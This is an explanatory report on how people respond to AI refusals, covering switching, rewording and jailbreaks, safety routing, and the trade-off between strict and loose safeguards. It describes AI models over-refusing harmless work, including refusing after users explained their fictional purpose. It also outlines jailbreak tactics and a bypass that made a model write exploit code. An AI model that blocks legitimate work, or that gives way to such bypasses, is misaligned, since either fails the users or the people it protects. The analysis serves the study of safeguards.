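Zhong and colleagues propose asking users to judge what an agent has done instead of what a command might do. Their system, YoloFS, holds back all file changes until the user has reviewed a list of them and accepted it. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS interrupted users less often than the usual prompts did, and the agent succeeded just as often. YoloFS still prompts the user before the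 agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak.

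## Moving to rival products and open-weight models

A programmer who tires of approval prompts can turn them off and keep using the same agent. Someone whose request a model refuses usually can't turn refusals off, so the obvious alternative is to ask a different model. People shown an answer and a refusal side by side nearly always prefer the answer. But it is much less clear that refusals make many of them switch products, and companies that adopt Chinese open-weight models seem to do so mainly for other reasons.

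### How refusals fare in a vote

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where a visitor types a request, receives answers from two models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand to train a classifier, then used it to sort all the answers. The classifier was about 88% accurate on answers held back for testing.

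Pasch separated ethical refusals from technical ones, which correspond roughly to El Touny's "should not" and "cannot". Pasch also counted disclaimers, in which the model states a reservation but attempts the task anyway.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
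| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals did worse than technical ones even after Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, how long the answers were and whether the other model had also refused. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical one by about 21. Voters seem more forgiving when a model lacks the ability to help than when it declines on ethical grounds. Longer ethical refusals lost less often than shorter ones, and disclaimers did far better than either kind of refusal.

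Many of the ethical refusals were probably false blocks. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for categories such as violence and illegal activity, raised no flag on 70% of the requests that led to them. Pasch's examples of unflagged requests include light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. The tool misses some harmful requests, so the true share of false blocks could be lower than 70%.

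Refusals of unflagged requests lost 55% of the time, compared with 43% for flagged ones. Pasch takes this as a sign that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly harmful. Part of the gap may arise because the other model is more likely to refuse a plainly illegal request too, which leaves the voter with two refusals. Consistent with this, refusals of flagged requests ended in a tie more often (45%, compared with 38% for unflagged ones).

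The penalty for refusing is large, but refusals were uncommon. Pasch's figures imply that ethical refusals made up about 4% of all the answers that lost. Some of them would have lost anyway. Pasch estimates that refusing raised the chance of losing by 32 percentage points, which comes to about 850 extra losses out of roughly 34,000, or about one in 40 of the votes that picked a winner.

### How moderation affects market shares

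A language model that refuses less can win some users even if its answers are worse. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena to estimate how much this matters. They built a discrete choice model, which infers what people value from the options they pick. It accounts for users' preferences for making risky prompts, the quality of each language model's answers, and the possibility of a refusal. They could then change the moderation rules in the discrete choice model and estimate how market shares would respond.

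One study found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source models, but refused more often. These refusals left room for weaker open-source models to compete on risky prompts. The study also found that requiring every developer to moderate equally strictly could increase market concentration in favour of the proprietary models.

Refusals can make a weaker model more useful on risky prompts, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a proprietary model's answer is worth 10 points to the user, an open model's answer is worth 7, and a refusal is worth nothing. On safe prompts, which neither model refuses, the proprietary model is better. On risky prompts, the proprietary model refuses 40% of the time and the open model 10%, so the proprietary model averages 6 points and the open model does slightly better, at 6.3.

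| Rule for risky prompts | Proprietary model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer sets its own | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Both refuse 10% | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| Both refuse 40% | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Under a uniform rule, the proprietary model wins whether the rule is loose or strict, because the models differ only in the quality of their answers. In the example, the proprietary model can refuse up to 37% of risky prompts before it falls behind an open model at 7 points. A smaller gap in quality lowers that limit, which drops to 19% if the open model improves to 9 points.

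The gap has been closing in cybersecurity, where false blocks are a frequent complaint. According to an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026), an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits by itself. It was about as capable at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A security engineer who leaves a strict American model therefore gives up less capability than before.

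Some of the risky prompts in the LMArena study are harmful, so the open models' advantage comes partly from requests that a good safeguard should stop. People may also send a different share of risky prompts to a comparison site than to a product linked to their name and bank card.

### Why a vote is not a cancelled subscription

Voting against a refusal is easy because the other answer is already on the screen, and the voter does not have to pay for it, move any files or learn a new product. A subscriber sees only the refusal and has to guess whether a rival would do better. The subscriber may also have months of saved conversations in the product and like how it handles everything else.

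People and companies can also use several models at once, which economists call multihoming. *One LLM to rule them all?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses Fradkin's finding that apps often combine several models. Suppose a subscriber makes 300 requests a month and the model wrongly refuses three of them. Taking those three to a free rival is much easier than moving all 300. The developer loses 1% of the requests but no revenue, and a count of cancellations would miss the lost requests.

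Someone who is blocked in the middle of an important job may cancel after a single refusal, even if the model handled the other 299 requests well. LMArena gives equal weight to votes from users who leave and users who stay, since each vote concerns a single exchange and does not record what the voter did next.

### The reaction to ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a reason to leave over safeguards. It began testing a router that moved messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model from the one the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first described the router as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower range of conversations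 than Turley described.

Paying users were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers", and notes that users could not disable the routing at the time. Many were already upset that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warm conversational style, when it launched GPT-5 in August. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests.

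For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Yiwen Wu (2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts that 6,270 accounts published on X between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model assigned at most one main theme to each of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to interpret. Interventions such as routing and safety mechanisms were the main theme of 7.9% of posts. Alternatives to GPT-4o, including other companies' products and older versions of the model, were the main theme of 2.3%.

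So even people who cared enough to campaign wrote few posts that were mainly about alternatives. One reason may be that they saw no good ones. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that no other model could properly replace it. Wu cites the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between dissatisfied customers leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). The hashtag captures complaints but probably misses most exits, because people who had moved to another product had less reason to keep posting. The average account also posted about ten times, so a few very active users may have shaped the percentages.

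Safeguards were only part of what users complained about. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found users angry that GPT-4o had disappeared without notice, that its replacement was less creative and reliable, and that they had lost the right to choose. In Wu's data, the largest peaks in posting came when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o and when it retired the model in February 2026.

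Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, found a similar mixture on Reddit. They examined 668,063 posts about AI models and compared opinion before and after each release. After GPT-5 came out, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, and many people complained about lost features and broken workflows. After GPT-5.1, complaints about limitations and censorship became less common, as did several other kinds of complaint. These figures don't measure how many users left, because people can complain about ChatGPT and still pay for it.

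OpenAI seems to have taken the complaints seriously. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o for people who wanted it, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). The company may have feared losing subscribers, or it may have been responding to bad publicity. Its records would show whether the people whose messages it rerouted most often were more likely to cancel. But rerouting might not be the reason they cancelled, because people who often discussed emotional subjects were probably also more attached to GPT-4o, and so more likely to leave when it disappeared.

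### People who took their work elsewhere

First-hand accounts can show that a refusal led someone to switch, but not how common this is. One of the clearest is from Herman Õunapuu, who switched from Claude Code to open-weight models partly because of a block. He might have stayed if applying for Anthropic's exemption had taken a minute and required no identity document.

Researchers have also had to switch models when one blocked their work. Lantern, a maker of anti-censorship software, summarises a case from *Dual Standards* (2026) in which a team wanted three models to judge whether chatbots' answers had been moderated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt on safety grounds, although the task was harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed all of it. The team had chosen Gemini and wanted to use it, so the blocking clearly caused the switch. Switching was also easy, since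 researchers who use models through an API can often replace one with another by changing a few lines of code.

The columnist Andrew Grush had more mixed motives (*I used to love Claude*, 2026). Claude refused to help with a short story in which aliens cast doubt on religious claims, and it kept refusing after Grush explained that it was fiction. It then accepted the same prompts in a new conversation. Grush had already considered leaving Claude for Gemini, which was better value, but hesitated because Claude was better at following long conversations. If he did leave, a survey that allowed only one reason could record price or refusals, but not both.

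In a poll in Grush's article, 36% of 168 readers agreed that Claude had become too preachy and pushed back too hard, while 39% reported no problems. Readers who click on an article about Claude getting worse are probably more dissatisfied than most users, and the poll had no question about whether they had left Claude.

A blocked user can usually find another model that will answer. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 biology prompts, ranging from harmless to dual-use, and gave them to 19 models in May 2026. Refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three of the most permissive models had hardly any safeguards and failed to refuse even prompts that every model should refuse. But a user with a harmless question would not have to choose one of those. According to the benchmark's results page, nine models reliably refused clearly dangerous prompts, and the share of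 harmless prompts they refused ranged from 3% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6.

Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, so a user who moves to open weights to escape refusals may encounter more of them. Kireyev and Vitorino found that open models refuse less on average across the models on LMArena, but this does not hold for every model or subject. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that Reddit users praised the abilities and price of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, but complained that it refused to discuss politically sensitive topics or deleted its answers.

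An employer may block an AI tool at work. An employee who then opens a personal account with the same product gets around the employer's safeguard but not necessarily the developer's, and the developer gains a customer. Some employees already had a personal account before their employer provided one, or prefer a product that the employer doesn't pay for. A count of personal accounts used at work would therefore be weak evidence about refusals unless it also recorded why people opened them.

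### Why companies adopt open-weight models

The joint House investigation examined why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. It ran for seven months and gathered documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Its report concludes that "cost, customization, and near-frontier performance" are driving adoption. In a July letter to DoorDash, the two committee chairmen had already listed competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation among the likely reasons, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

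That explanation is plausible given how these companies used the models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used them for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. Customers' questions about a late dinner or a holiday booking rarely resemble attacks, so false blocks probably had little to do with the choice of model, though they could have mattered more for coding.

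The investigation is weaker evidence about companies in general. The chairmen were concerned about dependence on China and wanted the United States to build cheaper open models, so they had more reason to ask about price than about refusals. They also examined only three companies closely. Some frustration with refusals could also fall under "customisation", because a company that can alter a model can change what it refuses as well as its writing style or the information it has about the company's products.

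*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which uses data from two marketplaces for AI models, finds that open-source models are 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence. Suppose a company sends a closed model a million requests a month at one cent each. Switching to an equally capable open model would save it $9,000 a month. If the closed model wrongly blocked 0.05% of the requests and the open model blocked none, switching would also prevent 500 false blocks a month. Each false block would have to cost the company $18 for preventing them to save as much as the lower price does. If the closed model wrongly blocked 1% of requests, each would have to cost only 90 cents.

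An individual with a flat monthly subscription has less financial reason to move to open weights than a company that pays for every request. Cancelling saves the individual at most the subscription fee, and running a capable open model requires expensive hardware or a paid hosting service. Refusals can therefore play a larger part in the individual's decision.

The same marketplace data show that the leading models change often. Customers move whenever a better or cheaper model appears, so some who leave after a refusal would have left soon anyway. Attributing all those departures to the refusal overstates its effect.

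Some people want open-weight models because they can remove the refusals. According to the House report, stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Once someone publishes the altered model, others can download it for free. Download counts for altered models are a poor measure of how many people have switched, because one person may download a file several times and never run it, while a single copy on a server can answer thousands of people. Some of the people who download these models had requests that were rightly refused.

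### How much switching refusals explain

For ordinary users and for companies with everyday tasks, refusals probably explain less than a tenth of the moves from one AI product to another. This estimate is a judgement from indirect evidence. On LMArena, ethical refusals decided about one vote in 40, and leading models refused harmless requests less often in 2026 than the models in Pasch's data did. The companies in the House investigation had strong reasons to switch that were unrelated to refusals. The estimate could be too low if a refusal annoys people much more than a mediocre answer does, because one refusal might then do more to make someone switch than many slightly better answers from a rival.

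The share must be higher among security engineers and biologists, whose harmless work Fable 5 blocked far more often than other users' work. For some of them, refusals may well have been the main reason to switch. Õunapuu's account shows how that happens, but a few accounts aren't enough to estimate a percentage. People who switch because of a block are also more likely to write about it than people who accept the fallback model's answer.

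Anthropic could estimate the share from its own records. Its August revision removed most fallbacks for biologists but should have made little difference to mathematicians. If false blocks had been driving biologists away, their cancellations should have fallen after 7 August relative to mathematicians' cancellations. Anthropic would also need to compare how much biology work each remaining subscriber sent to Claude, because a biologist who used a rival for blocked questions might never have cancelled.

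## Rewording and jailbreaks by users with harmless aims

Rewording a blocked request is often quicker than leaving the product, and most people who continue a conversation after a refusal do something like that. A smaller number try a jailbreak, often out of curiosity or for fun.

### Honest context, rewording, false claims and jailbreaks

A user can add honest context, such as that a violent scene belongs in a novel. A user can also reword the request, keeping the same aim but avoiding whatever set off the safeguard. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy (2025)*, a study of Reddit discussions, quotes a user of the image generator DALL-E who found the word "headshot" banned in requests for portraits. That user could write "portrait" instead. Other users misstate their purpose by inventing context, as when a student claims to be a nurse. Users can also copy a jailbreak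 that somebody else found and published, which may work on many other requests too.

These workarounds carry different risks. Using another word for "headshot" doesn't help someone plan an attack, but a general jailbreak might. A safeguard that can't verify the context a user gives can't distinguish honest context from a false claim.

Honesty about a harmless purpose sometimes backfires. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts that students wrote while defending computer systems in an American college contest. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. The results are dated, since the three models tested are from 2024. Attackers often make false claims of authorisation, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that models learned to distrust such claims.

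When the team removed the mention of authorisation, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. But they seem to have reworded only the refused prompts, so the rate could not rise, and resubmitting them unchanged might have produced part of the drop. The overall rates also imply that fewer than 150 prompts mentioned authorisation.

In a more recent test, *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0*, Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari (2026) asked AI models to design interactive stories. Fable 5 flagged four harmless creative prompts as cybersecurity content and kept flagging them on several retries. The team got past other refusals by repeating the prompt or stating that the content was fictitious.

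### What people do after a refusal

The best evidence on behaviour comes from public chat logs from 2023 to mid-2025. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did after a model refused a prompt with what they did after it answered a nearly identical one. This helps to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the topic. The analysis covers English conversations that began with a prompt showing at least a slight sign of risk. A language model sorted the users' next messages.

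| User's next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retries, rephrases or refines the request | 58% | 83% |
| Uses jailbreak-style tactics | 20% | 7% |
| Changes the topic | 10% | 8% |
| Complains | 8% | 1% |
| Anything else | 4% | 2% |

The table leaves out blank messages and, more importantly, users who stopped writing after the refusal. Only 3,046 of about 22,000 refused conversations continued, so roughly 86% ended at the refusal. Users retried or reworded their request after about 7% of all refusals and sent a jailbreak-style message after about 2%. Some users who stopped may have tried again in a new conversation or another product, which these counts would not include.

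Many conversations would have ended after one answer anyway. Kireyev found that a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points in 7 of 13 comparisons, and had no clear effect in the other 6. The largest drop was on the original GPT-4 in 2023, where a refusal appears to have roughly halved the share, from about 34%. GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, showed no effect, but fewer than 2% of its users would have continued even after an answer.

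The logs mix harmful requests with harmless ones, and they come from research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. Ordinary subscribers may behave differently.

A survey of British users seems at first to show far more resistance to refusals. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 28% had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, or about two-thirds of those who had ever met a refusal. The fieldwork took place in June and July 2024, so these findings are dated too.

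The two results are compatible because the survey figure is a share of people, while the log figure is a share of refusals. Someone who tries to get around one refusal out of 20 counts fully in the survey, but makes an attempt after only 5% of their refusals. The survey question was also broad enough to include simple rewording.

Smaller studies show some reactions that logs don't capture. The Reddit study covers 130 posts and 3,839 comments from before November 2024, mainly about creative work. Some users reworded their prompts or tried jailbreaks, and one described becoming so afraid of arbitrary warnings that they stopped using the tool. *Beyond the Single Turn (2026)* describes people who got refusals while seeking mental health support. Some came to accept the refusal as a machine "trying to be safe", and one switched from ChatGPT to Gemini.

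Repeating a prompt unchanged is also common. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), a study of queer artists, about three-quarters of attempts to generate an image used a prompt that the artist submitted more than once. One artist asked for a painting of Oedipus and the Sphinx three times because DALL-E 3 rejected the first two attempts. But artists also repeat prompts to get a better picture, so the study doesn't show how many repeats were workarounds.

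### Why people jailbreak

In the British survey, 231 people had tried to get output that a chatbot had refused to give. They could choose more than one reason: 56% wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities and limits, 52% did it for entertainment and 52% wanted specific information. Two gave reasons of their own. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

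The questionnaire did not offer blocked work or a harmful purpose as an answer, and few people would admit to a harmful purpose. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) between December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The interviewees mostly described curiosity and fun, and none reported wanting to do harm. But the researchers had looked for people who discussed their attempts openly online, which probably excluded anyone who wanted to keep their attempts secret.

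Creative writing is one source of frustration. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps (2025)* examined user reviews of AI apps. Among the reviews about moderation, 29% complained that the app blocked harmless prompts and 23% that it limited mature or violent stories. Only 6% complained that it let too much through.

Harmless motives are common, but nobody knows how rare malicious ones are. If AI systems stopped blocking harmless requests, many jailbreakers would still have a reason to continue. Only about half of the jailbreakers in the British survey wanted specific information, and some of that information was presumably dangerous.

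A jailbreak with a harmless aim can still break the rules. The policies of all 14 AI tools reviewed in the Reddit study forbade users to get around restrictions. One user whose account OpenAI had banned over DALL-E requests reported waiting five months to get it back.

### How a safety margin produces harmless jailbreaks

A wider safety margin makes it more likely that a jailbreak unlocks something harmless. Suppose a classifier blocks 10 dangerous kinds of task and, as a safety margin, 10 harmless kinds. A jailbreak that unlocks one blocked kind at random has a 50% chance of unlocking a harmless one. If the developer widens the margin to 90 harmless kinds, the chance rises to 90%.

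Attackers aim jailbreaks at dangerous tasks, but a person whose blocked request was harmless gets only harmless help if the bypass works. The danger depends on whether the same method also works on other requests. Anthropic therefore treats universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, as the most serious category. It reported on 30 June 2026 that nobody had found one for Fable 5.

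A wider margin can also increase the number of reported jailbreaks, because more people have a reason to try them and more of the responses they get count as bypasses. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

### The June 2026 suspension

One such report led to Fable 5's suspension three days after its launch. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

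The suspension also affected defenders, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to trusted partners for defensive security work. On 26 June the government let some US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

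Anthropic found that several weaker models, such as Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

That description fits the vulnerability searches better than the exploit, because Anthropic lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. The stronger reason to think the bypass did little harm is that attackers could get the same results from weaker models. This evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted Fable 5 back on sale, though the company reports that researchers at a US government testing centre also considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

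The classifier that Anthropic added in July to block Amazon's method also flagged routine coding more often. Although the bypass had exposed little danger, the response to it caused more false blocks, which gave more users with harmless aims a reason to look for workarounds.

### A scale for judging jailbreaks

The dispute showed that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic argued that without one, developers don't know which findings to fix first and governments don't know when to act. The company began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale based on four criteria.

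| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The method works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

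The four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if the criteria understate the risk, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it gets level 0.

The same jailbreak can therefore become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that made a model find it would have given attackers something new. Today it would score zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

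Amazon's method would also get level 0 if weaker models could do everything it unlocked. That rating would not independently confirm that the bypass was minor, because Anthropic proposed the criteria after the event. Starting with capability gain is sensible, since a jailbreak adds little danger if it only provides what attackers can already get. But the comparison has to cover everything the method might unlock. Weaker models matched the examples in Amazon's report, though the method could still have unlocked something only Fable 5 could do.

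### Whether harmless users help attackers

When safeguards block harmless requests, frustrated users may find and share workarounds that attackers then use. These users' attempts to get around the safeguards may also make real attacks harder to notice.

*User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms (2025)* found that users of OpenAI's video generator Sora treated its restrictions as puzzles and shared ways around them. *JailbreaksOverTime (2025)* describes a website that let visitors vote on jailbreaks in 2023, which made popular ones easy for novices to find. Some of these jailbreaks worked with almost any request, so an attacker could have used one that someone else had published for fun.

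None of these studies traces a method from a harmless user to a real attack. How useful a shared method is to attackers also depends on the safeguard. For example, 30 publicly known jailbreaks all failed in Fable 5's launch tests. Some attackers can also use open-weight models with their refusals removed instead of jailbreaking.

The argument that attackers can hide among harmless users who try jailbreaks depends on how many there are of each. Suppose a service has 100 attackers and a million other users, 1% of whom try a jailbreak in a given month. A monitor that flagged everyone who tried one would flag 10,000 harmless users and at most 100 attackers. If removing false blocks halved the number of harmless attempts, 98% of the flagged users would still be harmless. The monitor would have less to check, but it would still have to examine what people were trying to obtain to find the attackers.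 Grosse and Ebert warn that playful behaviour is hard to distinguish from a real attack, though they did not test whether this causes monitors to miss attackers.

Defenders of a wide margin reply that it makes attackers work harder before they reach anything dangerous. *Moderator (2024)* supports part of this with an experiment in which 32 people tried to make an image model produce forbidden pictures. They all succeeded quickly without moderation, but with it 65% did not succeed within 15 attempts, and the rest needed about eight times as many attempts. They could earn only an extra dollar by succeeding, so a determined attacker would probably have persisted longer.

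That experiment compared moderation with no moderation, but the dispute is over how wide the margin should be. A better comparison is between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which let users search source code for flaws. Fable 5.1 resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 had, which suggests that Anthropic could narrow the margin without making attacks easier. Anthropic had also revised the classifiers, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin.

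The other reply is that harmless attempts expose weaknesses before criminals exploit them. After Amazon's report, for example, Anthropic had a classifier against the method within three weeks. Public sharing by amateurs can help too. Inie and colleagues found that a few enthusiasts' collections of jailbreaks became a resource for developers. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice (2026)*, researchers who test models for weaknesses often said that seeing users share bypasses online had drawn them to the work.

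This benefit depends on the developer learning of the method and blocking it before an attacker uses it. A novelist who gets a gory scene past a filter has little reason to report it, especially if the terms of service forbid what they did. Anthropic now lets security researchers submit Fable 5 jailbreaks through the reporting platform HackerOne, so they can report a method without revealing it to attackers.

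## What workarounds cost safety

Developers usually measure what a safeguard stops while it is in use. How much it protects in practice also depends on how many people have switched it off or gone elsewhere. For a car feature, the relationship is simple:

protection = use rate × effect when in use

Suppose a strict lane system prevents 40% of lane-drift crashes when it is on, but half of drivers switch it off. Overall, it prevents 20% of those crashes. If a milder system prevents only 30% when on, but nine in ten drivers leave it on, it prevents 27% overall. So a stricter feature can protect people less, even if it works better for everyone who leaves it on.

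### What lane systems prevent

*Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) compared cars that had the warning with the same models without it, using police reports from 25 US states. The cars with the warning had 11% fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes, the types it is meant to prevent.

That comparison counted every car that had the feature, whether or not it was on. If 51% of drivers had it on, as observers found at dealerships in 2016, it prevented about 22% of these crashes when on (11% divided by 0.51). If 87% had it on, as in the 2023 count, it would prevent about 19% of these crashes overall, without any change in the technology.

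The use rate in this calculation comes from a different sample. The dealership cars came from nine makes around Washington, while Cicchino studied six makes across half the country. The effect of the warning when on would be 33% if only a third of drivers had it on, as in the first count of Hondas, and 15% if three-quarters did.

The formula also assumes that drivers who leave the warning on drive like those who turn it off, which may not be true. Cox and colleagues found that cars with the lane system on were nearly twice as likely to have the speed warning on too, which suggests that some people are keener on safety features in general. If those people also drive more carefully, they had fewer crashes to prevent, and the warning must be more than 22% effective to explain the result. But drivers who turn the warning off may be the ones who would ignore it anyway. If so, persuading them to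 leave it on would achieve less than the formula predicts.

People who bought the warning also differed from those who did not. The equipped cars had 18% fewer relevant crashes before Cicchino adjusted for drivers' age, sex and other characteristics, and 11% fewer after. The true effect could be smaller still if the adjustment missed other differences.

A rough check suggests that 22% is too high. IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) estimates that the warning would have prevented nearly 85,000 crashes in 2015 if every car had had it. If everyone had also left it on, the formula gives about 167,000. *Studies Find Lane Departure, Blind Spot Warning Systems Work* cites an older IIHS estimate that a perfect warning, always on, would prevent 179,000 crashes a year. The real warning would therefore have to prevent 93% as many crashes as a perfect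 one. That is hard to believe, because the IIHS also found that 34% of drivers in a sample of lane-drift crashes were physically incapacitated. The two estimates cover different years and may define relevant crashes differently, so this check is not decisive.

Cicchino was more optimistic, and estimated that constant use would bring the American results into line with larger effects found elsewhere. That is plausible for injury crashes. Cicchino found 21% fewer of them, which at 51% use implies a reduction of about 41% when the system is on. A Swedish study of Volvos, *The effectiveness of lane departure warning systems*, found 30% fewer head-on and single-vehicle injury crashes on all roads, and 53% fewer on faster roads free of ice and snow. But it included only 157 cars with a lane system, and the true figure behind the 53% could be as low as 11%. For crashes of all severities, 22% is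 well short of the reduction of nearly half that another study found in American truck fleets.

The newest large American study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found much smaller effects. It comes from PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, and covers 7.7 million cars in police-reported crashes. Cars with only a lane warning had 2% fewer single-vehicle road-departure crashes than cars with no lane system, a difference that could be due to chance. Cars that also had lane-keeping had about 5% fewer. By contrast, automatic emergency braking cut the rate at which cars ran into the vehicle ahead by 49%.

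PARTS had no data on which features were turned on, but the dealership counts allow a rough estimate of how well each feature works when it is on.

| Feature and type of crash | Reduction among equipped cars | Assumed use | Implied effect when on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane warning, all relevant crashes (2018 study) | 11% | 51% | 22% |
| Lane warning, injury crashes (2018 study) | 21% | 51% | 41% |
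| Lane warning with lane-keeping, road departures (2025 study) | 5.3% | 51% to 87% | 6% to 10% |
| Automatic braking, rear-end crashes (2025 study) | 49% | 93% | 53% |

Automatic braking prevents many more crashes than lane systems do, and that can't be mainly because drivers leave it on more often. If half of drivers switched it off, it would prevent about a quarter of the crashes it is designed for, while a lane system that every driver left on would prevent perhaps a tenth of the crashes it is designed for.

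The IIHS expects the rise in use to bring larger reductions in crashes, but the data so far do not confirm this. PARTS found no significant difference in the effect of lane systems between model years 2015 to 2019 and 2020 to 2023, though the margins of error are wide enough that a modest improvement is possible. Annoyance with lane systems probably reduces safety somewhat, but making them work better for the people who already use them may matter more.

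### When a stricter AI safeguard backfires

With AI, the calculation also has to include what happens after people leave, because they usually switch to another product with its own safeguards.

The numbers in this example are invented. Safeguard A stops 95% of harmful attempts, but 30% of the users who would make those attempts leave for another product. Safeguard B stops 90%, and only 10% of those users leave. The other product stops 20% of harmful attempts.

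Under A, the stricter safeguard, 70 of 100 harmful attempts stay with the original product and 3.5 of them succeed. The other 30 move to an alternative, where 24 succeed. Under B, 90 stay and 9 succeed, while 10 move and 8 succeed. If the alternative is as capable as the original product, 27.5% of the possible harm remains under A and 17% under B, so the stricter safeguard is worse.

If the alternative can do only a tenth as much harm, attempts that move to it count for a tenth as much. The stricter safeguard, A, is now better because it leaves 3.5 plus 2.4, or 5.9%, while B leaves 9 plus 0.8, or 9.8%.

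| Harm the alternative can do, compared with the original | Harm left under A | Harm left under B |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 27.5% | 17% |
| About a third | about 12% | about 12% |
| A tenth | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| None | 3.5% | 9% |

A stricter safeguard therefore reduces harm when a dangerous capability is scarce, but can increase it when the capability is common. With these numbers, the two safeguards do equally well when the alternative can do about 34% as much harm.

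The example also assumes that people give up when a safeguard stops them. A determined attacker would take the blocked request to the other product. If every attacker did that, and nobody left beforehand, A would let through 5 attempts out of 100, and 76 of the remaining 95 would succeed elsewhere, for a total of 81, compared with 82 for B. The stricter safeguard is slightly better here, even though the alternative is equally capable, because it loses nobody it would have stopped for good.

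So a stricter safeguard backfires only if it drives away people who would have given up after a block. One example is someone who uses an AI model mostly for ordinary work, leaves because of false blocks, and later makes a harmful request on impulse to a model that answers it. Against a committed attacker, how strict the safeguard is matters much less than what other models can do. If most serious harm comes from committed attackers, overcautious safeguards probably cause less direct harm than the first calculation suggests.

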